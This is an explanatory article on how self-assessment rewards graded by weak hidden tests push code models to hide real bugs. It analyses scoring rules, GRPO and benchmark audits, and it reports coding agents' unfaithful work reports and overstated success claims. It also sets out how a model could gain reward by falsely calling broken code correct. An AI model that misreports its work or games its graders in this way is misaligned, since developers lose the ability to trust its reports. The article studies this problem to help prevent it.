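# How weak test suites penalize code models for honestly reporting real bugs

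## Hidden tests, correct code and rewards for self-assessment

A code model is a language model that writes and edits software. Developers train such models largely by running the programs they write and rewarding those that pass a set of tests. Some researchers also train models to judge whether a program works, and treat the same test results as the correct answers. This second use requires more thorough tests. When a program contains a bug that no test triggers, a model that reports the bug contradicts the test result and loses reward for a true statement, while a model that predicts the test result gains reward. This is one case of a general problem in AI safety, which is how to train a model to report what it knows when whoever grades the report knows less.

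### Hidden tests

In a typical task the model receives a written description, often with an existing code base, and submits a program. A grader then runs hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it writes the code or reports on it. Most tests supply an input and compare the program's output with an expected one. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks that works this way. Many steps of a task come with public checks that the model can run as it works, but a separate program grades the result, mostly on cases the model has not seen, and each step earns either 1 or 0. The hidden cases stop a model from tuning its program to the grader's exact inputs.

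Much of the training material comes from real projects. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) start with a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to a project) that resolves a reported issue, and separate the fix from the tests that came with it. They accept a test script only if it fails on the code before the fix and passes on the code after it. This shows that the tests can distinguish one broken version from one repaired version, but it is little evidence that they would catch other mistakes a model might make. The Qwen Team also note that the procedure does not guarantee that the tests match the task description.

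### Passing and correct

A program is passing if it passes every hidden test. It is correct if it does what the task asks on all valid inputs, including those the tests don't cover.

Suppose a task asks for a function that takes a year in the Gregorian calendar and returns true if it is a leap year. A model submits a function that returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. The hidden tests check 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the function passes all four. But it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The function is wrong for only three years in every 400, so a test on a randomly chosen year would expose the bug less than 1% of the time. The four tests are so weak that they would also accept a function that returns true for every even year.

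Excel has the same bug. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that Lotus 1-2-3, an early spreadsheet program, made this assumption first, that it made leap years easier to handle and harmed almost no date calculations, and that Excel adopted it to share Lotus's numbering of dates. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Excel still displays 29 February 1900 as a valid date. Whether the short rule counts as a bug depends on the task. The rule is correct from 1901 to 2099, so a specification that limited the input to those years would make the function correct.

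A false positive is a wrong program that passes the hidden tests, and a false negative is a correct program that fails them. False negatives are not rare, and they often arise because a test requires a detail that the description omits. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, in which annotators flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

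Researchers often treat a program that passes its tests as correct. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, state that they follow common practice in code benchmarks, under which a program is "considered correct if it passes all tests". Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, call the unit tests a correctness oracle. This shortcut may do little harm when researchers compare models on a benchmark, provided that the tests misgrade all the models at about the same rate. It has other consequences when the test result is used as a reward.

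### Reinforcement learning from test results

In reinforcement learning a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward likelier in future. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, summarize as favouring outputs that beat the group average. For each task the model writes a group of programs, say eight, and the grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. GRPO then scores every program against the others for the same task:

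score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If two of the eight pass, the average reward is 0.25, and each passing program scores about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text that received positive scores and less likely to produce the rest. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

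This calculation uses only the test results. The leap-year function without the century rule earns the same reward of 1 as a correct function, and training strengthens whatever reasoning produced the faulty code.

### Rewards for a verdict

A self-assessment reward is a training reward for a model's statement about whether its own solution works. In its simplest form, the model answers yes or no and gets the reward if its answer matches the grader's result.

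Chen and colleagues trained three small models in this way on their own answers to mathematics problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each batch. They did so partly because practice at solving problems does little to improve a model's ability to check solutions. Training the smallest model to solve problems left its accuracy at judging another model's solutions unchanged at 46%, while training it to judge solutions raised that accuracy to 62%.

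*SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) trains a model to judge code written by a different model. The judge receives +1 when its yes-or-no verdict matches the unit test result and −1 when it does not. The same rule would also work for self-assessment. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the tests, rose from 57% to 78% over the whole of training.

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a model's own programs. A single model writes solutions to programming problems and then rates them from 1 to 10, with the test results as ground truth. The main version of the method shows the model two solutions at once, and a simpler version shows one. The ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rating earns reward only if it is within 0.2 of the test result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), and it earns more the closer it is. Without that threshold, the model learned to play safe with ratings around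 0.5. The threshold fixes this, but the model now gains most by giving the highest rating when it expects a pass and the lowest when it expects a fail, so the rating doesn't show how sure it is.

### Rewards for a stated probability

In the second common form, the model can express doubt by stating a probability that its solution works. The reward depends on how accurate that probability is.

One standard for such statements is calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 80% of the programs it gives an 80% chance of working do work. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts statements into bins by confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate in each bin. But a model that solves 60% of its tasks and gives every program a 60% chance of working is perfectly calibrated, even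 though its estimates don't help distinguish good programs from bad ones.

The Brier score grades each statement separately. Write q for the stated probability and c for the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is (q − c)², and lower is better. A statement of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the solution succeeds and 0.64 if it does not. If the true chance of success is p, the expected cost works out as

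(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the q the model states, so the model does best by stating q = p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this penalty from the ordinary task reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

An answer with a stated success probability of 0.8 earns a reward of 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. Damani and colleagues prove that the penalty does not encourage a model to submit answers that are sure to fail, even though it could avoid the penalty on them by stating a probability of 0. If p is the true chance of success and q is the stated one, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to succeed and stating its true chance of success.

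The proof requires the penalty to have an upper limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has no limit, an answer with an even chance of success has an expected reward of about −0.19, which is worse than the reward of 0 for a deliberately wrong answer labelled "certainly wrong". Singh and colleagues warn that a model in their set-up may similarly gradually start writing empty programs, which are easy to rate as failures, if it trains on pairs of wrong solutions.

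In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on factual questions, the added penalty cut expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed (62.1%, against 63.0% under the plain reward). *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extends the method to agents, which are models that act over many steps. At each step of a simulated household task, the agent estimates the chance that the whole attempt will succeed, and a reward based on the Brier score scores each estimate against the final outcome. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

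None of these experiments with stated probabilities involved code. Damani and colleagues compared each answer with a known one, and for a sum or a factual question, matching the answer key is nearly the same as being right. For code, the tests determine c, so p becomes the probability that the program passes. This is fine if the model is asked to predict whether the program passes, as in the work of Rakasi and colleagues, who define the stated confidence as the chance that the solution will pass all tests. Campos and colleagues ask the model whether the implementation is correct, but mark its answer by the tests. A model asked that question can improve its score by reporting whether the code will pass the tests instead of whether it is correct.

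### Why developers want honest reports

Developers rarely follow every action a coding agent takes on a long task, so they often rely mainly on its final report to learn what it did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that users had disputed and agents had then retracted, 69% overstated the success of the task. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up a disputed claim.

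An agent's report of success is also weak evidence that it succeeded. Across nine frontier models, Zeng and colleagues found that in 52% of failed steps the agent declared the step complete and named no shortcoming. Steps declared complete in this way failed the hidden tests 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The models varied considerably. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26% of the steps it reported this way and 43% of its steps overall, while Grok 4.7 failed 82% and 86%. Passing tests that the agent wrote itself are also weak evidence of success. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which features change over several stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests for the new feature.

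Hidden tests exist in training and in benchmarks, but a developer who asks for a new feature usually has none. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark that gives an agent 20 successive requests on one code base, withholds every verdict from the agent because unattended work comes without feedback. An honest report is therefore most useful for code that no test covers, where test results are also least suited to judging the report.

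### The four cases

A program can be correct or wrong, and it can pass or fail. The leap-year task supplies an example of each combination.

| | Passes the hidden tests | Fails the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | A function with the full century rule | False negative: the same function, if one of the tests copies Excel and expects 1900 to be a leap year |
| **Wrong** | False positive: the function that checks only whether the year divides by 4 | A function that returns true for every year, which fails on 2019 |

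A self-assessment reward that takes its labels from the tests depends on whether the program passes, even when that differs from whether the program works. When a correct program passes or a wrong program fails, the test result is right, and a true statement about the code earns the reward. When a correct program fails the tests (a false negative), a model that truthfully says its program works loses reward.

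The problem arises with false positives, where incorrect code passes the tests. A model that submits the leap-year function that only checks divisibility by 4, and adds that it gives the wrong answer for 1900, has described its program accurately. Its statement is still scored as an error because the function passed. How much reward the model loses depends on the form of the reward, and how often this happens depends on the strength of the tests. A model that says the function works receives the full reward, whether it overlooked the bug or noticed it and left it out.

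## How an accurate bug report loses reward

A model that finds a bug in its own program usually can't be sure whether the hidden tests will catch it too. The reward it can expect to lose by reporting the bug honestly depends on how likely the tests are to miss it.

### The chance that a program passes

Let c be the model's probability that its code is correct. (In the formulas above, c was the outcome of a single attempt. From here on it is a probability.) Let m be the miss rate for the bugs the model suspects, meaning the chance that the program passes if it is wrong. Let r be the chance that the tests reject the program if it is correct. A program can pass because it is correct and the tests accept it, which has probability c(1 − r), or because it is wrong and the tests miss the bug, which has probability (1 − c)m. Adding the two gives

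P(pass) = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)m

The same two error rates appear in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), which studies how to pay people for predictions when the payer sees only an error-prone version of the outcome.

The formula is equivalent to P(pass) = m + (1 − m − r)c. As c rises from 0 to 1, P(pass) moves from m to 1 − r. If the tests miss 60% of the relevant bugs and never reject correct code, even a program that is certainly broken has a 60% chance of passing. Liu and Chen exclude the case where m + r = 1, because P(pass) then equals m for every c and the test result gives no information about correctness.

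When the tests never reject correct code, P(pass) is never below c. When they make both kinds of error, the errors cancel and P(pass) equals c at c = m/(m + r). With m = 0.6 and r = 0.2, that point is c = 0.75. Code that the model is 95% sure is correct then has a 79% chance of passing, while code it is 5% sure is correct has a 61% chance.

### The cost under the Brier score

When the tests decide the outcome, the expected Brier loss from stating q is

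expected loss = (q − P(pass))² + P(pass)(1 − P(pass))

The loss is smallest at q = P(pass). A model that states c instead pays, on average, an extra

(P(pass) − c)²

The proof by Damani and colleagues covers this case because its general version allows any yes-or-no signal as the outcome, even an inaccurate one. In their own experiments, they found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly.

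Take the leap-year function that checks only whether the year divides by 4. Suppose the task description gives no range of years, and the model puts a 5% chance on the intended range being 1901 to 2099, where the short rule is right. It expects the tests to use mostly recent years, so it thinks there is a 60% chance that they miss the bug if there is one. It has no reason to think that they reject correct code. Then c = 0.05, m = 0.6 and r = 0, and

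P(pass) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62

If the model honestly reports 0.05, it loses about 0.90 when the program passes and almost nothing when it fails, for an average of 0.56. If it reports 0.62, it loses 0.14 on a pass and 0.38 on a failure, for an average of 0.24. The difference is 0.32, the square of the 0.57 gap between the two reports. Under the combined reward that Damani and colleagues use, where the model also earns 1 for a pass, it earns an average of 0.06 if it reports honestly and 0.38 if it reports 0.62.

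If the labels showed whether the code was correct, the honest report would earn more reward instead. Reporting 0.05 would lose about 0.05 on average and reporting 0.62 would lose 0.37, so the gap would again be 0.32.

The honest model also looks badly calibrated. If it gives many such programs a 5% chance of being correct and 62% of them pass, a calibration measure based on the tests shows a gap of 57 percentage points. A developer who saw only that figure would conclude that the model was far too pessimistic about its code.

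A model that knows about the century rule could add it instead of reporting that it's missing. With r = 0, a complete fix raises the chance of passing from 0.62 to 1, so the ordinary reward for passing encourages the fix. The conflict therefore matters most for bugs that the model suspects but can't locate, or can't repair with the time and tools it has. But the gain from a repair is 1 − P(pass), which shrinks as the miss rate rises and is zero if the tests are certain to miss the bug.

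Weather forecasters face the same problem. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out that when observations are imperfect, proper scoring rules favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. His examples include tornadoes and aircraft icing. A forecaster who knows that observers overlook some tornadoes can score better by lowering their forecasts.

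Both Ferro and Liu and Chen show how to correct the score when the error rates are known. For the Brier score with r = 0, the method of Liu and Chen leaves the loss on a pass at (1 − q)² and replaces the loss on a failure with

[q² − m(1 − q)²] ÷ (1 − m)

In the leap-year example, a model that reports 0.05 now receives a bonus of about 1.35 whenever a test exposes the bug. The bonus offsets the losses when the tests miss it, and the average loss falls to 0.05, the same as with perfect labels. A developer could instead leave the reward unchanged and convert the model's reports back. A report of 0.62 with m = 0.6 implies c = (0.62 − 0.6) ÷ 0.4 = 0.05.

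Both methods require the miss rate for the specific kind of bug. An average over all tasks is inadequate if some bugs are much easier to miss than others. Neither method works for a bug that the tests always miss, because both formulas then divide by zero.

### The cost under a logarithmic score

The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −ln q if the program passes and −ln(1 − q) if it fails. It is also a proper scoring rule, so the best report is again P(pass), but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. In the leap-year example, the honest report of 0.05 gets a penalty of 3.00 on a pass and 0.05 on a failure, for an average of 1.88. Reporting 0.62 gets an average penalty of 0.66, so the honest report's average penalty is 1.21 higher.

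The extra cost keeps growing as the model becomes surer of the bug. The following figures use m = 0.6 and r = 0.

| Honest report (c) | P(pass) | Extra Brier loss | Extra logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 1.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.604 | 0.35 | 2.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.6004 | 0.36 | 3.47 |

The extra Brier loss levels off at m², or 0.36, but the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A model that reports 0 for a program that then passes incurs an infinite logarithmic loss. This score therefore strongly discourages a model from ever reporting that a bug is certain, even when it has run the program and got the wrong output.

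*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) analyzes a related case in which a fixed share of recorded answers are flipped at random and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities then does worse than one who avoids extreme numbers. If one answer in ten is flipped, a forecaster who cuts off extreme values does best with limits of 17% and 83%, which reduce the average loss from 0.60 to 0.58. The gain is small because most questions have no extreme probability and the errors go both ways. With missed bugs and r = 0, every error makes a wrong program look like a success, and the model loses most on the bugs it is most confident about.

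### Yes-or-no verdicts

Under Hu and Chong's reward of +1 or −1, the expected reward is 2P(pass) − 1 for answering "works" and 1 − 2P(pass) for answering "broken". Answering "broken" therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P(pass) is below one half. Singh and colleagues' rating rule has the same threshold.

This makes a yes-or-no verdict less sensitive than a stated probability to a gap between c and P(pass). Under the Brier score, any gap changes the best probability to report, while the best verdict changes only if c and P(pass) are on opposite sides of one half. The table shows a model that gives its program a 5% chance of being correct, with r = 0.

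| Miss rate (m) | P(pass) | Extra Brier loss for reporting 0.05 | Expected reward for "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.01 | +0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.08 | +0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 0.73 | −0.81 |

If a model is sure of a bug, P(pass) is m, so it gains by reporting the bug as long as the tests catch more than half of such bugs. A less certain model needs stronger tests to gain by reporting "broken". The miss rate must be below 0.375 at c = 0.2 and below 0.17 at c = 0.4.

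*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that, for a simple class of label errors, a classifier trained with a proper loss keeps its accuracy in the long run but does not recover the true probabilities. It concludes that judging robustness by accuracy alone can make an unreliable model look reliable. Similarly, a code model trained with fairly good tests may give the right verdict on most programs and still state probabilities that are too high for the broken ones.

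Tests that reject correct code have the opposite effect. With c = 0.8, m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, P(pass) is 0.42, so a model that is 80% sure its program works earns more reward by calling it broken. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,001 tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym and found that 55% had a test that rejects some correct fix. For a given program, r may be well below 55%, since a correct fix may happen to match whatever detail the test requires.

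GRPO updates the model based on these differences in reward. Suppose the model gives eight verdicts on one broken program that passes its tests, six of them "broken" and two "works". The two "works" verdicts get more than the group's average reward, so training makes the false verdict more likely. If all eight verdicts are "broken", they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group.

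Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that training on correct programs can still make a model more likely to call broken ones "correct", because it learns to give that verdict on the correct ones. They study a scheme that rewards "correct" without checking it and rewards "buggy" only with a valid counterexample, which changes the threshold. In their code experiments, every broken program represents one that the tests miss, so m is 1.

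Scoring a judge by its agreement with unit tests can hide accurate bug reports among its errors. On the test set, Hu and Chong's trained judge rejected 13,668 attempts, of which 4,242 had passed the unit tests. All 4,242 count as errors. In some of them the judge may have correctly noticed a bug that the tests missed, but agreement with the tests can't distinguish these from false alarms.

### When the model can predict what the tests will miss

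A fixed set of reliable tests always gives the same result for a given program. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that once an answer exists, its objective chance of success is either 0 or 1, and any remaining uncertainty comes from the predictor's limited information or computing power. So an m of 0.6 reflects the model's uncertainty about the tests. As the model learns more about what they check, its m for each bug moves towards 0 or 1.

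Suppose a model knows that 100 programs are broken, but 30 of them pass the tests. If the model can't tell which 30 will pass, it should treat all the programs alike. Its best verdict is then "broken" every time, which is honest and agrees with the tests on 70 programs. If it can tell which ones will pass, it does best to say "works" about those 30 and "broken" about the rest, which agrees with the tests on all 100. Under the Brier score, the figures are as follows:

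| | Reports | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 0 for every program | 0.30 |
| Best reports if the model can't tell which programs pass | 0.30 for every program | 0.21 |
| Best reports if it can tell | 1 for the 30 that pass, 0 for the rest | 0 |

When a model can predict the tests, the extra reward it loses by being honest rises from 0.09 to 0.30. More generally, for a model that is certain of its bugs, the average extra reward lost is the average of m² over those bugs. This equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rates, so for a given average miss rate, the model loses more reward when it can tell which bugs the tests are more likely to miss.

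The two models also differ in how much information their reports contain. If m is the same for every bug, the reports are too high but keep their order, and a developer who knows m can convert them back. If the model adjusts each report to what it knows about the tests, it reports 1 for both a correct program and a broken program that is sure to pass, so no later conversion can separate the two.

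A model can learn to make these predictions only if the errors are predictable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) stresses that weak tests produce systematic errors, because the same wrong program always passes the same tests. If a grader instead reverses 30% of its results at random, the model can't predict which ones, so "broken" remains the better verdict on every program it knows is broken. When a test suite passes 30% of broken programs, a skilled model can predict which ones will pass and gain reward by falsely calling them correct.

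Such regularities can be obvious. The benchmark that Zhang used for training has an average of 3.1 original tests per task. A model that sees many such tasks might learn that three short tests tend to use small, ordinary inputs and will probably miss a bug on an empty list or a very large number. It could learn this from the rewards without seeing any of the tests.

### Two questions with the same label

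In the leap-year example, the honest answer is 62% when the model is asked whether the hidden tests will pass and 5% when it is asked whether the code is correct. If the developer labels both answers using the test results, a given number earns the same reward whichever question the model was asked.

A model asked whether a function will pass its tests can be honest and still earn the most reward. It can predict a pass and add that the function is wrong for 1900. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a critic on this kind of question by having it predict whether a program will pass or fail. But they also describe unit tests as a direct measure of correctness, and they let the code-writing model use the critic's feedback only when the critic agrees with the test results. If the critic reports a real bug that the tests miss, the disagreement counts against using its feedback.

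Hu and Chong's judge decides whether an attempt resolved the reported issue, but the tests determine the judge's reward. The early stage of its training has a similar weakness, because the judge learns from a stronger model that compares a passing attempt with a failing one and explains why each succeeded or failed. When the passing attempt is a false positive, the judge learns from an explanation of why the program succeeded, even though the program is wrong.

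Researchers often blur the difference between passing tests and being correct in their measurements too. Rakasi and colleagues define P(True) as the share of a model's sampled solutions that pass all tests, but describe it as the probability that the model produces a correct solution.

Changing the tests can change whether a program is labeled correct, even though the program stays the same. In *MARGIN*, Armstrong (2026) asks models how confident they are that their solutions are correct, and uses test results to learn how far to adjust each model's confidence. Two of the experiments run the same programs on a larger set of tests. Some programs that used to count as correct may now count as wrong, although the code and the model's stated confidence are the same. Armstrong's adjustment learns to match the grade, and an honest prediction of the grade should depend on which tests the grader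 runs, unlike an honest answer about whether the code is correct.

The wording matters even if a model trained on test results learns that "correct" means "passes the tests". Such a model may not be lying when it calls the leap-year function correct, but it still misleads a developer who asks whether the function works, because the developer wants to know about 1900 as well.

Asking the two questions separately removes the direct conflict, because the developer can reward the prediction about the tests and leave the statement about correctness out of the reward. However, this reward doesn't directly train the model to judge correctness, and only experiments can show how well the skill carries over from one question to the other. Improving the tests while keeping the original wording narrows the gap between the two honest answers, but closes it only for programs on which the tests and the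 task agree.

### The argument in numbered premises

The conclusion of the full argument is that a self-assessment reward based on hidden tests trains a model to withhold accurate reports of bugs the tests are likely to miss. The argument has four premises.

1. **Wrong code passes.** Some programs that do not do what the task asks pass every hidden test. This is an empirical claim, and how often it holds depends on the tests. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, at least 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong, though this is the share of passing programs that are wrong and not the miss rate m.

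2. **The model can tell.** For some of these programs, the model's own estimate of correctness is well below the chance of passing. This is also empirical, and the evidence is less clear. In an exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models recognized their own false positives only weakly. If a model has no idea that its code is wrong, it has no accurate report to withhold.

3. **The reward favours the label.** When c and P(pass) differ, the Brier and logarithmic scores pay more, on average, for reporting P(pass). A yes-or-no reward pays more for the wrong verdict when c and P(pass) fall on opposite sides of one half. This is mathematics, and it holds for any model and any programming task as long as the reward has one of these forms and the tests supply the label.

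4. **Training finds what the reward favours.** The model actually moves towards the reports that earn the most. This is empirical, because a proof about the best possible report doesn't show that a training run reaches it. A model may never try the dishonest report, or it may learn only the average pass rate and not which programs pass. In the household tasks studied by Hathidara, the agent's average stated confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, against a success rate of 0.057 per step, and much of the gain in calibration came from learning that average. The agent also became somewhat better at telling likely successes from likely failures early in an attempt.

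## How often wrong code passes, and how far stronger tests help

Few researchers doubt that wrong programs sometimes pass tests. In 2023 a project called EvalPlus added many tests to HumanEval, an early benchmark of short functions, and models' scores dropped. How often this happens on the tasks that developers train on now is still an open question. Most audits measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, but the penalty for an honest bug report depends on the miss rate m, the share of wrong programs that pass. Converting the audits' figures into m changes which benchmarks look weak.

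### Wrong patches in SWE-Gym

Zhang and colleagues measured false positives on 512 SWE-Gym tasks, after removing or repairing tasks where they found that the tests rejected correct fixes. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, attempted each task eight times and produced 1,854 distinct passing patches (sets of code edits).

Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then labelled each patch correct, incorrect or uncertain. The models saw the issue and the relevant code, but not the hidden tests or the reference fix (the project developers' own change). For each patch they labelled incorrect, they also supplied scripts intended as counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues ran these scripts on the original code, the reference fix and the patch. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models labelled it incorrect and a script gave the same output on the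 original code and the reference fix but a different output on the patch. Such a script shows that the patch broke something that used to work.

This rule misses patches that repair only half of the reported problem and break nothing else. Even so, 484 patches (26.1%) met it. Another 37.3% remained undetermined, including 172 patches that both models classified as incorrect but for which no script gave the required result. Both models classified the remaining 36.6% as correct.

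The models often disagreed. Claude called 705 patches incorrect and GPT 1,088. Two of the human authors therefore labelled a small sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Of 15 patches counted as false positives, one author judged 10 wrong and the other 12. Each also judged 1 of 15 supposedly correct patches wrong. If the same share of all the patches counted as false positives were wrong, 17% to 21% of passing patches would be confirmed false positives. Some of the 172 patches without a working counterexample, another 9%, could also be wrong, which could bring the total to roughly a quarter. That makes a quarter a reasonable estimate, though 15 patches is a small sample to check it with.

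False positives occurred on both easy and hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues grouped tasks by how many of the eight attempts passed, and in every group between 19% and 36% of the passing patches were false positives. Of the 432 tasks with a passing patch, 224 had at least one false positive. On one task from pandas, a Python library for data tables, five of the six passing patches were false positives, including one that ignored a parameter called "into".

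### From wrong passes to a miss rate

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 50 of them pass, which is close to the 49.8% pass rate on these tasks. If 26% of the passing solutions are wrong, that makes 13. If the 50 rejected solutions are all wrong too, there are 63 wrong programs, and the tests missed 13 of them, so m is about 21%. With a for the share of programs that pass and w for the share of passing programs that are wrong, the conversion is

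m = aw ÷ (aw + 1 − a)

This estimate of m assumes that every rejected program is wrong. The earlier removal of unfair tasks makes this plausible, but if 10 of the 50 rejected programs were correct, m would be 13 out of 53, or 25%.

The calculation also uses distinct patches to represent all attempts, although a model may write the same patch several times. At a 49.8% pass rate, 512 tasks with eight attempts each give about 2,040 passing attempts, so fewer than 200 were repeats. m would stay between 19% and 25% whether all or none of the repeats were wrong. The undetermined patches could change m much more, raising it to 39% if all of them were wrong.

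A miss rate of 21% is well below the threshold of one half for yes-or-no verdicts on known bugs, but it is an average over tasks that differ greatly. The table applies the formula to tasks of different difficulty, holding w at 26%.

| Attempts that pass | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 4% |
| 4 of 8 | 21% |
| 6 of 8 | 44% |
| 7 of 8 | 65% |

Because w was roughly level across the difficulty groups, the miss rate must climb steeply as tasks get easier for the model. For w between 19% and 36%, the miss rate is 3% to 5% on tasks where one attempt in eight passes, and 57% to 72% on tasks where seven in eight pass. Most wrong attempts at hard tasks fail in obvious ways, but the model rarely makes obvious mistakes on easy tasks, so a larger share of its mistakes there are ones the tests don't check for. The average miss rate looks low because most wrong programs come from hard tasks.

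A task from pydantic, a Python library for validating data, is an extreme case. Eight attempts produced seven distinct patches that passed the tests, and five of those were wrong. At most one attempt failed, so the tests missed at least five-sixths of the wrong attempts.

This unevenness also matters under the Brier score, where the extra loss from reporting known bugs is the average of m². If m is 21% for every bug, the extra loss is about 0.04. If m is 90% for a fifth of the bugs and 4% for the rest, the average miss rate is still about 21%, but the extra loss is about 0.16.

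### Audits of benchmark submissions

The SWE-Gym figures come from a small model. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited frontier models' submissions to five benchmarks. For each passing submission, an agent running GPT-5.5 lists the task's requirements, looks for ones the submission may violate, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the submission fails it. A second agent, judging by the task description alone, discards tests that check for something the task didn't ask for.

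Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%) were wrong. The last column below applies the conversion to their counts, again assuming that every rejected submission is wrong.

| Benchmark | Submissions | Passing | Passing but wrong | Wrong share of passing | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
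| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |
| All | 8,862 | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 26% |

SWE-Marathon and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people screened for quality, have nearly the same miss rate, even though SWE-bench Verified looks seven times as reliable by the usual measure. Models pass 80% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, so it has few failures as well as few false positives. None of the five benchmarks has a clear advantage for rewarding bug reports.

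The 24% figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably too low. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit which found that most of the Verified tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct fixes. If half of the 195 rejected submissions were correct, the miss rate would be about 38%.

Some of the missed bugs are easy to see. One SWE-bench Pro task was to make Navidrome, a music server, store the paths of album images in a new database column. A submission by GPT-5.6 added the field to the program but never created the column, so the program could not save the paths. The one graded test checked only that a folder scan found a file called cover.jpg. Navidrome's own database tests fail on this submission, but the benchmark doesn't run them. If the model had reported the missing column, a reward based on the graded test would have counted the report as an error.

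In other cases, whether the code is wrong is debatable. Yao and colleagues found unclear requirements in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. In one task, all 30 submissions they checked set a flag to true where the reference solution sets it to false, and the task description supported either choice. They therefore do not fault a submission for breaking an unstated requirement that most models skip. This rule avoids penalizing reasonable readings of the task, but it also excuses mistakes that most models make.

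The share of passing patches found to be wrong can depend heavily on how strictly an auditor defines "wrong". Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, also examined DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that passed, or 0.9%, compared with 43.5% in the table. The two audits used different models and versions of the benchmark, but much of the gap seems to come from the last step of the audit. Of the 1,344 patches, 542 behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened these and agreed that 47 were wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed 12 of the 47, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan treats the 12 as a lower bound. No person labelled any of these patches, and the true share could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and 43.5%.

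Rajan found similarly low rates in training data. SWE-smith includes 5,016 agent attempts that its developers kept because they passed their tests, and then used to train a coding model. Rajan took 873 attempts whose patches differed from the reference fix and ran both versions on model-written inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two gave different results on an input that the issue described, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, the figure was 6.4% if both reviewers had to judge a fix wrong and 10.5% if either one was enough. In R2E-Gym, another training collection, 16.7% of 485 patches differed in this way, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% wrong.

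At a pass rate of 50%, a wrong share of 6.9% means a miss rate of only about 6%. Rajan's figures are far below the 26% in SWE-Gym partly because they cover only inputs the issue describes. Zhang and colleagues counted any behaviour that a patch broke, including behaviour the issue never mentioned. A developer would want to know about both kinds of bug.

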